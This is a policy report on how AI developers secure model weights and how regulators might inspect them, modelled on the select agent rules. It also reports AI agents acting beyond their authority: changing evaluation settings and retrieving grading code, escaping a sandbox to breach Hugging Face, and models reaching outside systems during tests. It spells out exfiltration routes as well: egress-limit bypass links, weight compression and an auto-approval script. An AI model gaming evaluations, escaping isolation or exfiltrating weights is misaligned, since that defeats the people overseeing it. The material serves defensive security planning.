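- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used the company's own scale. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its "ASL-3" security standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4, and said that the controls were aimed mainly at attackers other than states. Despite the name, ASL-3 is not RAND's SL3.
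- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required security controls for any model it rated "High" for a dangerous capability. If a model reached "Critical", OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate controls.

Google DeepMind's version is the easiest for outsiders to judge because it refers to a scale developed by someone else. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) thought that such inconsistency, together with competition between companies, raised doubts about whether voluntary promises were adequate. They compared four ways of governing AI security and rated self-regulation lowest for the security it would achieve. The rating is a judgment rather than a measurement, but they based it partly on seven American schemes for enforcing security in other industries.

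The companies can also change these promises. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes several changes to the company's policy since its previous report, including new thresholds for automating AI research and for developing chemical and biological weapons. Where a framework ties security to such a threshold, moving the threshold changes the level of security required, even if the text about security stays the same. Anyone checking a developer against its framework should record which version applied at the time of the check.

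The Risk Report has a long section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. That section spends less than a page on weight security, in an appendix on how Anthropic monitors its models inside the company. An outsider can't judge Anthropic's weight security from that page. The brevity is not evidence of poor security, however, because a detailed public description would help thieves, and RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish everything.

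It is hard to find out which security level any company has reached. In an undated talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. She noted that nobody had stated this publicly. If her estimate was right, most of these developers could not yet reliably stop a dishonest employee, though they may have progressed since.

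### Certificates and attempted break-ins

Business customers often ask an AI company for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on whether a company's controls are well designed and, in the fuller version, whether they worked over several months. An ISO 27001 certificate means an outside body found that the company has a proper system for managing risks to its information.

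These audits have some value because an outside auditor checks records, for example to see whether managers removed access for people who had left. CDC inspectors do much the same when they compare an entry log with a list of approved staff.

But the company has considerable influence over which systems the audit covers. It may include the product that customers use and leave out the computers it uses to train new models. The auditor also does not have to try to steal anything. RAND includes neither document in its overview of the five benchmarks. It does list NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive information, at SL3 and the strictest general tier of the federal rules for cloud services at SL4, but each is only one item among dozens.

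An attempted break-in is better evidence of whether controls hold up against an attacker. How much better depends on who tried, for how long, and what the company let them do. At SL3, RAND expects a well-funded outside team that can read the design and code, plays the part of an insider, and focuses particularly on the weights. RAND lists bug-bounty programs, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws, one level lower. Such a program can show that a weakness exists, but if nobody reports a way to reach the weights, it may be because nobody skilled enough looked or the rules put the weights off limits.

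### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the startup Cathedral said that its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as running programs, had got into Anthropic's internal systems through the company's bug-bounty program. The agents exploited weaknesses in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and in less than 12 hours found a way to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and staff messages. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, relays both sides' accounts from the Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report.

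Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said they had not reached users' conversations, source code or model weights. It also said the researchers had earlier spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software directly. According to the Chinese news report *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (Ifeng, 2026), Anthropic also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

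Cathedral said this showed a serious mismatch between new methods of attack and the defenses around America's most vulnerable technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken the program's rules and failed to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible.

Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic is neutral. Cathedral sells protection against attacks of this kind, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, Cognition, read the draft at the Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found significant problems. He thought managing outside software is hard for every company but Anthropic could have done better, Ifeng reported.

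Stamos's criticism is the most useful part for a reviewer. RAND's SL2 benchmark calls for a review of suppliers' security, and at SL3 suppliers should be about as secure as the developer itself. Anthropic's business systems seem to have fallen short of that in October 2026. We can't tell whether the weights were at risk. Cathedral did not reach them, but it says it deliberately limited what it touched, so a less restrained intruder might have succeeded. But a developer may guard its weights far better than its payroll, and it is mildly reassuring that the direct attempts failed.

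Yildirim mentions a similar case at OpenAI, where an "ethical hack" revealed flaws in the software around the weights. The flaws exposed the ChatGPT accounts of several employees.

### People and AI agents on the inside

Also in October, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room used by executives. The FBI is looking into whether the engineer wanted to pass information to the Saudi government, according to Yildirim. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) says OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights.

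Until a court decides the case, the accusation is unproven. If it is true, the target would have been know-how and plans, because a hidden recorder picks up conversation. Even the strictest limits on who can read the weights would not have protected that information.

AI agents working inside a company raise a newer problem because they may have some of an employee's access. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026), five of its agents ran commands on the company's own research computers on July 19, 2026, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code. The account does not establish whether those computers could reach any weights, but the agents took actions OpenAI had not authorized on research computers, which RAND says are among the places where a developer has to protect its models.

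OpenAI's agents also escaped an isolated test environment that July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face reported the breach, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that it was responsible, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record.

In four incidents, Anthropic's models got into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the open internet. Anthropic called this "a failure of operational security", as well as a problem with how the models behaved, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

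Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three of the incidents. The search missed a set of records that also involved internet access. Staff noticed those records in August while gathering material to share with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious.

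Anthropic's first search of its own records was incomplete, as were the laboratory self-inspections that found far fewer problems than CDC inspectors did. Anthropic deserves some credit for widening the search and publishing the result, but it noticed the omission only because it was preparing to show the records to someone else.

These incidents matter for weight security because the higher RAND levels depend on isolation, although no weights were stolen and one outside partner had built all four of Anthropic's faulty tests. At both companies, a system that was supposed to be isolated was not. OpenAI's agents broke out, and in Anthropic's case nobody had confirmed that the connection was closed. Staff at the Atlanta anthrax laboratory made a mistake similar to the one in Anthropic's case when they trusted a method they had never tested on spores. A developer may check the isolation of its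 weights much more carefully than that of a test, but a reviewer should ask the developer to show how it does so.

### What outside reviewers learned

METR has examined parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026, with different access each time:

| Published | Subject | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research, February report | The report and some non-public material | Not stated in METR's summary |
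| October | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report, and nothing else | Could veto publication or redact anything |
| November | Automated research, August report | The private version and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

In the first of these reviews, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. In the November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

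In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. After reading examples that appeared in the internal report but not the public one, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

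The reviewers assessed monitoring meant to catch misaligned models. A system for catching people who steal weights could be better or worse. The review was "relatively lightweight" by its own description, and the reviewers inspected no computers. Anthropic did not use its right to redact, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its feedback.

Even so, the public report gave readers a more favorable picture than the underlying evidence justified. Similarly, in 2014, CDC's published account of the anthrax incident left out the unlocked refrigerators that USDA inspectors had found. In both cases, noticing the problem required access to more than the published report. Two examples can't establish how often this happens, but they are a reason to see the material behind a developer's public description of its weight security before accepting it.

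Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk of misalignment in AI agents that the companies use internally. Competing developers will therefore let the same outsider examine sensitive matters, at least when they volunteer and accept the terms.

### The gap that nobody has measured

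The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that controls at Anthropic and OpenAI did not always work as the companies intended. They involved business software, test environments and research computers, so they are only indirect evidence about the security of the weights. They do not show that the weights are easy to steal, because the companies may have concentrated their effort on protecting them, as RAND advises. None of the incidents is known to have involved stolen weights, but this is no reason to assume the weights are secure.

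A lack of reported thefts is especially hard to interpret when the thief might be a state, because a developer whose weights had been copied by a state group might look just like one whose weights were safe. According to RAND, most groups capable of long, careful intrusions go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

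Some ordinary facts would narrow the uncertainty, such as how many people and programs can read the full weights, how many copies exist, and whether a capable outside team has recently tested whether it could steal them. A developer could share these facts with a reviewer in confidence, without publishing anything useful to a thief.

Weight security is in one respect easier to check than misalignment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature where the risk is losing control of AI, because there are no settled ways to measure that risk and companies don't make standardized claims that anyone can cleanly verify. Companies don't make standardized claims about weight security either, but it can be tested. A developer can put a dummy file the size of the weights where the weights would be stored, and an outside team can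 try to steal it.

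## What an AI developer would register, and when

Before anyone can test a developer's defenses, a law has to specify which developers must register, what counts as holding weights and when the reviewer arrives. Part 73 settles the same points for pathogens. Under the strictest of the four schemes that Mitch and colleagues compared, an AI developer would follow much the same steps as a laboratory. It would register and assess its model, receive a risk tier, submit a security plan, and then go through review, approval and inspection. Those steps transfer easily, but the definitions behind them are harder to transfer because the government wrote them for pathogens, which exist before a laboratory acquires them.

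### What goes on the list

The eCFR text of Part 73 names 44 agents and toxins, so a scientist can find out before ordering a culture whether it requires a certificate. The government can name them because people have already seen what they do. The National Research Council's *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) considered whether the government could instead regulate organisms by the danger their genetic sequences predict, and concluded that this was not feasible and would not be for the foreseeable future. It found that the only reliable guide to an organism's hazard was experience with it. A new pathogen therefore stays off the list until scientists have studied it.

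A list of existing models would always leave out the one a developer is about to train, just as a list of known pathogens leaves out new ones.

The committee did think a more modest method would work, in which software sorts sequences into known families. This lets officials draw a clear line around the listed organisms without predicting how dangerous each sequence is. AI laws take a similar shortcut when they use the amount of computing in a training run as a rough guide to danger, since a developer can estimate that amount in advance.

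Part 73 also covers genetically modified versions of a select agent. A laboratory can ask the government to exclude a weakened strain, but it must supply scientific evidence, and the rules apply again if anyone manipulates the strain to restore its virulence. Model weights need a similar rule because developers make compressed copies of their models and train smaller ones to imitate them. The safest default would be to treat every such version as sensitive until the developer has shown the regulator that it is much less capable.

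Even good evidence that a pathogen or a model is weak can turn out to be wrong. Starting as early as 2001, laboratories received what everyone thought was a vaccine strain of *Brucella*, which is not a select agent. According to CDC, new tests in 2009 showed that it was a different strain, which was a select agent. A model that seems harmless may likewise prove more capable once someone finds a better way to test or use it, and by then many people may have copies.

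### Computing power, forecast ability or the company

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Neither law requires a developer to pass an inspection before training. The EU requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. California requires developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

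Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give two ways to estimate the computation used in a training run, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture. The usual hardware calculation multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. Suppose a developer plans to run 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40% of that. The total is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the European threshold and under the Californian one. The run would cross the European threshold after about two weeks.

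A law that applied only once a run had crossed the threshold would therefore miss the start. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the threshold. PPC Land's *eu clarifies ai model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that they may know this during planning, because they allocate computing power well ahead. SB 53 is less suitable for an early review. It covers developers that have trained a large model or started to, so a newcomer has no duties under it until its first large run starts.

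Computing power is also becoming a worse guide to danger. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Training it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models of this type also do better when given longer to work on an answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. The count is open to dispute too, because a developer could include or omit the computing used to produce artificial training data or to repeat part of a run after a failure. A company near the threshold has a reason to choose the lower figure. As computing gets cheaper, more and more ordinary models will cross any fixed threshold.

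A trigger based on forecast ability would track the danger more closely. For example, the law could cover any model that its developer expects to significantly help someone make a biological weapon. But Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, and that developers will avoid looking for them if finding one brings new legal duties. The forecast would also come from the developer, and before training there is no model to check it against. The EU uses ability as a secondary test. The Commission can designate a model below its compute threshold if the model matches the most advanced ones, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not.

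Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. A company's spending changes more slowly than its technology, and the company knows its budget before it starts a run. This trigger also suits security, because vetting staff and guarding research secrets involve the whole company and have little to do with any single model.

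Some proponents of a spending trigger concede that it would miss smaller developers if dangerous abilities became widespread. A company might also divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, although regulators in other fields already have ways to treat connected companies as one. SB 53 does this by adding a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates.

A spending trigger also does not identify which of a company's many training runs a reviewer should examine to prevent theft. Combining the three triggers would work better than choosing one. Spending would determine which developers register, planned computing would determine which runs need approval, and the model's forecast ability would determine the security level. A bad forecast would then do less damage, because the weights would still get some protection.

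California may soon improve the definitions in SB 53. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify whether it does.

#### Models that the developer plans to publish

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the US government's voluntary review of AI models apparently leaves out open-weight models, and argues that it should cover them because they can be dangerous too. The exemption makes more sense in a review that deals only with theft, but it should begin when the developer publishes the weights, not when it plans to. Developers decide whether to publish one model at a time. Meta, for example, kept the weights of Muse Spark 1.1 private and planned to release those of version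 1.2. A developer might also plan to publish a model, find in testing that it is too dangerous to release, and be left with weights that nobody had guarded properly.

### Who possesses a file

Under Part 73, a person has access to an agent if they could gain possession of it. That test works well for model weights, but it would cover many more people than the developer's own staff.

Developers often train models on computers that belong to a cloud provider. If the provider's engineers could read the weights, the provider has access and should register too, unless the developer shows that encryption or some other barrier keeps them out. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on companies that operate large computing clusters. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, these companies would have had to know who their customers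 were and be able to shut down the computers training an advanced model. The duties were aimed at controlling who trains models, not at preventing theft, but they would have made the operator responsible in its own right.

A network company that only carries encrypted weights is more like a courier. Part 73 requires approved people to pack and receive shipments of select agents, but it does not require the courier to have the same approval. The network company could be treated the same way, as long as it never holds the decryption key.

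A contractor who receives a copy of a model to modify has full possession of the weights, but one who tests the model by sending it questions has no more possession than a customer does. Part 73 refers to individuals, but the definition also has to include software, because an AI agent with permission to read the storage system could copy the weights as easily as an employee could.

Every copy of the weights needs protection, including every checkpoint and every copy that answers users' questions, but the developer would not have to list them all. Part 73 requires an inventory of living agents only when they are in long-term storage, such as a freezer, though its security rules also apply to cultures in use. Similarly, the developer would keep a list of saved files. For copies running in the memory of chips, it would register the sites and systems that run them, because those copies start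 and stop with demand and a list of them would soon be out of date.

A large model is usually spread across many chips, so one machine may hold only a fragment of its weights. Part 73's exemption for small amounts of toxin could be adapted to this. It covers up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin, but the limit applies to everything under one lead scientist's control at any time, so a lab cannot qualify by dividing a larger stock between freezers. A limit on fragments of weights should likewise apply to everything that one person or program can access.

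The select agent rules require a laboratory to report a theft or loss immediately, even if it has already recovered the agent. Under SB 53, stolen weights count as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a foreign state had copied its best model would not have to report it under that provision unless someone was hurt. A register of weights would be of little use unless developers also had to report thefts, whether or not they caused harm.

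### Before the run or during it

A laboratory can pass its inspection before the first vial arrives, but a model's weights develop gradually during training, so the date for an AI developer's review is partly a matter of judgment.

The best argument for reviewing security before a training run is that a checkpoint from late in the run can be worth nearly as much as the finished model, and the strongest protections are difficult to add once the run has begun. Engineers cannot easily rebuild a network so that data can leave by only one narrow route, or check where the equipment came from, while thousands of chips are in use. The developer would have to stop the run or accept the weakness until the run ended.

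One argument against reviewing security before training is that nobody yet knows how capable the model will be, so the reviewer might require expensive security for a disappointing model or too little for a surprisingly good one. Under Part 73, a hospital laboratory that finds a select agent in a patient's sample must secure it, report it and, in most cases, transfer it to a registered laboratory or destroy it within seven days. Similarly, a developer whose model proved too capable for the site it was on could lock down the weights and tell the regulator, then move them to an approved site or delete them within days.

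The government was much slower when it added agents to the list. In October 2012 it listed the SARS virus and two other viruses, gave holders 60 days to declare them, and allowed those without a certificate about six months to meet the rules. If an AI developer had six months to secure an unprotected model, a thief could copy it many times before the deadline.

Delay is a more serious objection. Most of the laboratories applying for registration in 2024 had been waiting since an earlier year, and a wait that long would be too expensive for a developer with thousands of idle chips. But much of the delay would come from tying the review to the run. A select agent certificate applies to a place and lasts up to three years. A regulator could likewise inspect a cluster while the developer was still installing it, then approve each run based on a short filing about what had changed.

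A law might also create a pause during which the review could take place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He had risks other than theft in mind, but a security review completed during the wait would not lengthen it.

The remaining objection is that much of a model's ability now comes late in training. After the long first phase, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that this and other later training took 10% to 20% of the computing, and many observers expected the share to rise. But a thief who took the weights just before that stage would have avoided 80% to 90% of the computing, and could try to do the rest. The late gains are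 therefore a good reason to add a second check partway through training rather than to postpone the first.

It can also be hard to say when a run begins. SB 53 counts the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward a model's total. A developer might train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then months later add 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning and cross the threshold of 10²⁶. A review before that last step would be better than none, but the original weights would already have existed for months, and only an earlier inspection of the site could have protected them.

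### Changes that reopen approval

A registered laboratory may not change its rooms, agents, activities or personnel without written approval. The anthrax incident of 2014 shows how a dangerous change can get past such a rule. The laboratory involved, in Atlanta, already worked with anthrax, and its scientist was trained in the normal procedures. Only the method of preparing samples was new, and staff went ahead without an approved plan. Staff who saw the experiment as a small variation on their usual work would have had little reason to think it needed permission.

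An AI developer's rule should therefore name events that a busy engineer will recognize. "Significant changes" is too vague. The rule also has to leave most changes alone, because engineers adjust a large system constantly and some adjustments are urgent. If Part 73's blanket ban on unapproved changes applied to software, a developer would have to wait for permission to repair a flaw that attackers were already using. A workable division might look like this:

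| Change | What the developer does first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new data center or cluster will hold weights | Waits for an inspection | The reviewer approved a different building and network |
| A partner or cloud provider will receive a copy | Confirms that the recipient has its own approval | The copy is only as safe as the place that holds it |
| A new training method gives more people, programs or sites access to the weights | Submits a written plan and waits for approval | The approved limits on access may no longer hold |
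| Tests show more ability than the developer forecast | Secures the weights, then reports | The model may need a higher security level |
| The company changes its owner or its head of security | Applies for approval | Part 73 treats such changes the same way |
| Engineers install a security patch or remove someone's access | Records the change | Waiting would leave the weights less secure |

New training methods are the easiest of these to overlook, because researchers think of them as science rather than security. Reinforcement learning, for example, typically needs many copies of the model to attempt tasks, and the system keeps sending them updated weights. A developer that switched from ordinary training to reinforcement learning could greatly increase the number of machines holding its weights without adding a building or hiring anyone.

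Basing approval on who can reach the weights also avoids an argument about what counts as a new model. Developers often build one by modifying or combining old ones, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a general definition could keep up. The EU treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. That threshold may be reasonable for deciding who writes the documentation, but a company making a much smaller modification can still put a complete set of weights on a poorly guarded server.

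Part 73 requires a laboratory to check everything in a collection of stored agents when it moves the collection, and to check a lead scientist's stored stock when that person arrives or leaves. Material tends to get lost at these times. A developer could likewise search for forgotten copies when it closes a cluster or a research leader resigns.

### Remote copying, short-lived models and few developers

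According to the National Research Council, the select agent rules work best when they follow known stocks from one registered holder to the next, which its committee called a chain of custody. The committee noted that after the 2001 anthrax letters, investigators struggled to trace laboratory stocks of one strain because records from before the rules were so poor. This part of the precedent applies least well to model weights, because an attacker can copy them from abroad without removing the original, and the copying would not appear in the official record of transfers. Registration can show who is supposed to have the weights, but the developer needs separate defenses to keep others from getting them.

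AI models are overtaken quickly, so a regulator could release old weights from the rules and keep its list short. The smallpox virus in the Bethesda cold room was still alive after about half a century, whereas a leading model may soon have cheaper rivals. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. The regulator should not release weights because of age alone, since an old model that could help someone make a weapon still can. A better test is whether anyone can already download an equally capable model, because a thief would then gain very little by stealing the old one. Because models are replaced so quickly, a three-year certificate could also outlast several generations of them, and the regulator would have to review models much more often than that.

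Having few developers to inspect would mostly help a regulator. The select agent program made 196 inspections in 2024. If ten AI developers shared that many, each would get almost 20, enough for inspectors to get to know every company's systems, although each company may have many sites. But the regulator would find it harder to learn what works. Even with 500 inspections to compare, auditors could not tell whether surprise visits found more problems, and ten developers would provide far too few cases for such comparisons. The regulator would have to learn mainly by investigating individual failures in depth, as USDA inspectors did in Atlanta.

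## Inspecting an AI developer before a training run

Unlike a CDC inspector, an inspector of AI developers has no official standard to work from yet. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the US government's computer security standards, plans to include controls for AI developers in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* project. As of October 2026, the project listed only a concept paper and an outline for a different kind of AI system.

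The most detailed substitute is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose contributors include security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. It adapts NIST's general catalog of security controls to protecting model weights from the most capable states. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and it is stricter than most developers need today, but it is still useful for inspections at lower security levels because it lists specific things to check.

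The method of inspection is more settled than the standard. Under NIST's scheme, assessors examine documents and settings, interview staff and test the system. NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) says assessors should find out whether staff have implemented a control correctly, whether it operates as intended and whether it produces the desired outcome. It warns that assessment is not about "generating paperwork to pass inspections or audits". A correctly implemented control can still fail to produce the desired outcome, as when Dugway's staff correctly followed their procedure for killing anthrax but live anthrax remained.

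Larkfield is an invented developer with 400 employees. It plans to train a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips in a rented data center, and the finished weights will take up 2 terabytes. The regulator has required SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and dishonest employees. Inspectors begin ten weeks before the run. Several of Larkfield's faults resemble ones that investigators found in real laboratories.

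Because the new weights don't exist yet, Larkfield's inspectors look at how staff treat the weights of the company's previous model. They also use a dummy checkpoint, a 2-terabyte file of random numbers that Larkfield's systems handle like a real one.

| Step | Claim to test | Evidence that would settle it | Sign that a control exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of files and systems | The weights will be only in these places and can leave only by these routes | The path of a dummy checkpoint; settings copied from the network equipment | Engineers draw the system differently from the official map |
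| List of access | Only these people and programs can read the weights | Permissions exported from the live system; attempts by people it should refuse | Someone typed up the list for the inspection |
| Search for copies | The developer knows where every copy is | A scan of all storage, with a random sample checked by hand | Signed statements that staff have found nothing |
| Walk-through and interviews | Staff work as the plans describe | Routine work that inspectors watch; approvals for changes that inspectors chose | Staff can recite a rule but can't show when they last used it |
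| Penetration test | Attackers of the required class cannot take the weights | A skilled team's attempts to steal the dummy | Earlier tests put the weights out of bounds |
| Findings by severity | The developer's repairs work | A repeat of the test that exposed the fault | A repair marked "done" that nobody retested |
| Decision | Protection will be ready before there is much to steal | Serious faults repaired and retested before the start | A deadline that nobody in particular has to meet |
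| Unannounced visit | The approved system is still the one in use | Current settings and permissions, compared with the approved ones | Log entries that staff all made on the morning of the visit |

The four kinds of failure seen in 2014 were unlisted material, an unvalidated safeguard, a procedure changed without review, and staff who departed from the plan. The map and the search are the best defenses against unlisted material. The penetration test is aimed mainly at unvalidated safeguards, and the interviews at procedures changed without review. Departures from the plan can turn up at any step, but inspectors are most likely to see them on the visit during the run.

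### Where the weights go

Larkfield's map shows the weights in three places: the memory of the chips, a checkpoint store in the same building, and a backup at a second site. An engineer saves the dummy, and the inspectors track where it goes. Within an hour, a program has copied it to a fourth place, a store that the evaluation team uses to test each checkpoint. The map omitted this store by mistake, because the team set it up during the previous run and whoever drew the map worked from the original design.

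In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, every system that needs direct access to the weights sits inside a "weight enclave", an isolated part of the network with as little software in it as possible. SL3 does not require that much isolation, but inspectors can still apply the idea by asking whether each system on the map needs the weights at all. Larkfield's evaluation team, for example, mostly needs the model's answers, so it could send questions to a copy in the protected area without ever holding the weights file.

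The map also has to show the routes data can take out of the cluster, because Larkfield relies heavily on limiting outgoing data. Its equipment lets out no more than 10 gigabytes a day. RAND lists such hardware limits at SL4, which is above the level Larkfield is required to meet. Anthropic has the same type of control, which its *Activating ASL3 Protections* described as "preliminary" in May 2025.

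Such a limit is attractive because it doesn't depend on knowing how the thief got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. Two terabytes is 2,000 gigabytes, so a thief who used all of Larkfield's daily allowance would need 200 days, more than twice the length of the run.

That holds only if the limit applies to every route. The inspectors copy the settings from the network equipment, compare them with the map, and find a link that the data center's owner uses for remote repairs. It bypasses the limit and carries 1 gigabit a second, or 0.125 gigabytes. Sending the weights out over this link would take 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours. Cutting the allowance on the main route to zero would make almost no difference, because the fastest route determines the time.

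The figure of 200 days is too optimistic even without a second route. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that thieves could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, which would cut the 200 days to between two and 13. The main experiments used small models, so the figures are less certain for a large one.

Time matters because a slow theft gives the defenders more chances to notice it. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance of detection each day. If that chance is 2%, a thief who needs *T* days escapes notice with probability 0.98 to the power *T*:

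| How the weights leave | Time needed | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|
| Through the limit, uncompressed | 200 days | 2% |
| Through the limit, compressed 16 times | 12.5 days | 78% |
| Through the limit, compressed 100 times | 2 days | 96% |
| By the repair link, uncompressed | 4.4 hours | Over 99% |

The 2% is an assumption, and a fixed daily chance is a simplification. A sudden transfer of 2 terabytes should be much easier to spot than a slow one if somebody is monitoring the link. Nobody at Larkfield was monitoring it, because the security team did not know the link existed.

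If Larkfield wants the theft to take 200 days even when the thief can compress the weights 100-fold, it must lower the limit to 100 megabytes a day. That may be workable during training, when little besides logs and test results has to leave the cluster. It is harder once the model serves customers, though *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that ordinary text compresses very well, so a developer could send the same answers under a stricter limit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends restricting and monitoring all outgoing channels, and letting a message leave only if it answers an incoming request.

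Thiergart and colleagues would have developers use encrypted physical media for any transfer above the limit. This keeps large transfers off the network, but someone could carry out the whole model on a disk in a bag. Inspectors should find out who encrypts the disks, who has the keys and who counts the disks in and out.

Finally, the inspectors test the daily limit of 10 gigabytes by trying to send 12 in a day. The main route stops the transfer at 10, but the repair link lets all 12 through. The test takes little effort, and Dugway needed a similar test of its radiation treatment.

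### Who and what can read them

Larkfield's policy allows 14 named people to read the weights. The inspectors ignore the policy at first and export the permissions from the live system. They find 61 people: the 14, another 41 who can open the evaluation team's store, and six administrators who could give themselves permission. They also find nine programs, including an AI agent that restarts failed jobs. All of these belong on the list if the rule for weights follows Part 73's definition of access.

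An export like this takes minutes, but it shows only what the settings should allow. So the inspectors ask three employees who aren't listed in it to try to open the dummy, and the system denies all three access. The inspectors should choose these employees themselves.

Anyone who copies the weights at Larkfield is supposed to get a colleague's approval first. Anthropic describes two-person approval as one of its controls, and the SL5 draft includes it too. Thiergart and colleagues consider it particularly important because a private company's background checks are a limited defense against a sophisticated adversary. An inspector can't reliably tell which of the 14 might take a bribe, but requiring a second approval means that a thief has to corrupt or deceive two people.

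The inspectors look at the last 300 requests for approval. None was refused, and 240 were approved within two seconds. An engineer explains that a run stalled one night while everyone who could approve a restart was asleep, so the team wrote a script that supplies the second approval automatically. This was a reasonable way to keep thousands of expensive chips in use, but it lets one dishonest employee, acting alone, copy the weights, which SL3 is supposed to prevent.

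An auditor who checked that the log showed two approvals for every copy would have found no problems. The timing revealed the script. A record with no refusals is worth half an hour of an inspector's time, though it doesn't prove a fault, since colleagues may only ask for what they need.

### Looking for copies that nobody listed

Larkfield gives the inspectors a list of 4,000 storage locations, such as shared folders, cloud accounts and the drives of individual machines. Software scans all of them for files larger than 50 gigabytes and finds only checkpoints that Larkfield has listed. The inspectors then choose 59 of the locations at random and search them by hand.

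Inspectors check 59 locations because, if 5% of the locations (200 of the 4,000) hold an unlisted checkpoint, a sample of that size will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Each sampled location has a 95% chance of not holding one, so the chance that none of the 59 does is 0.95 to the power 59, or just under 5%.

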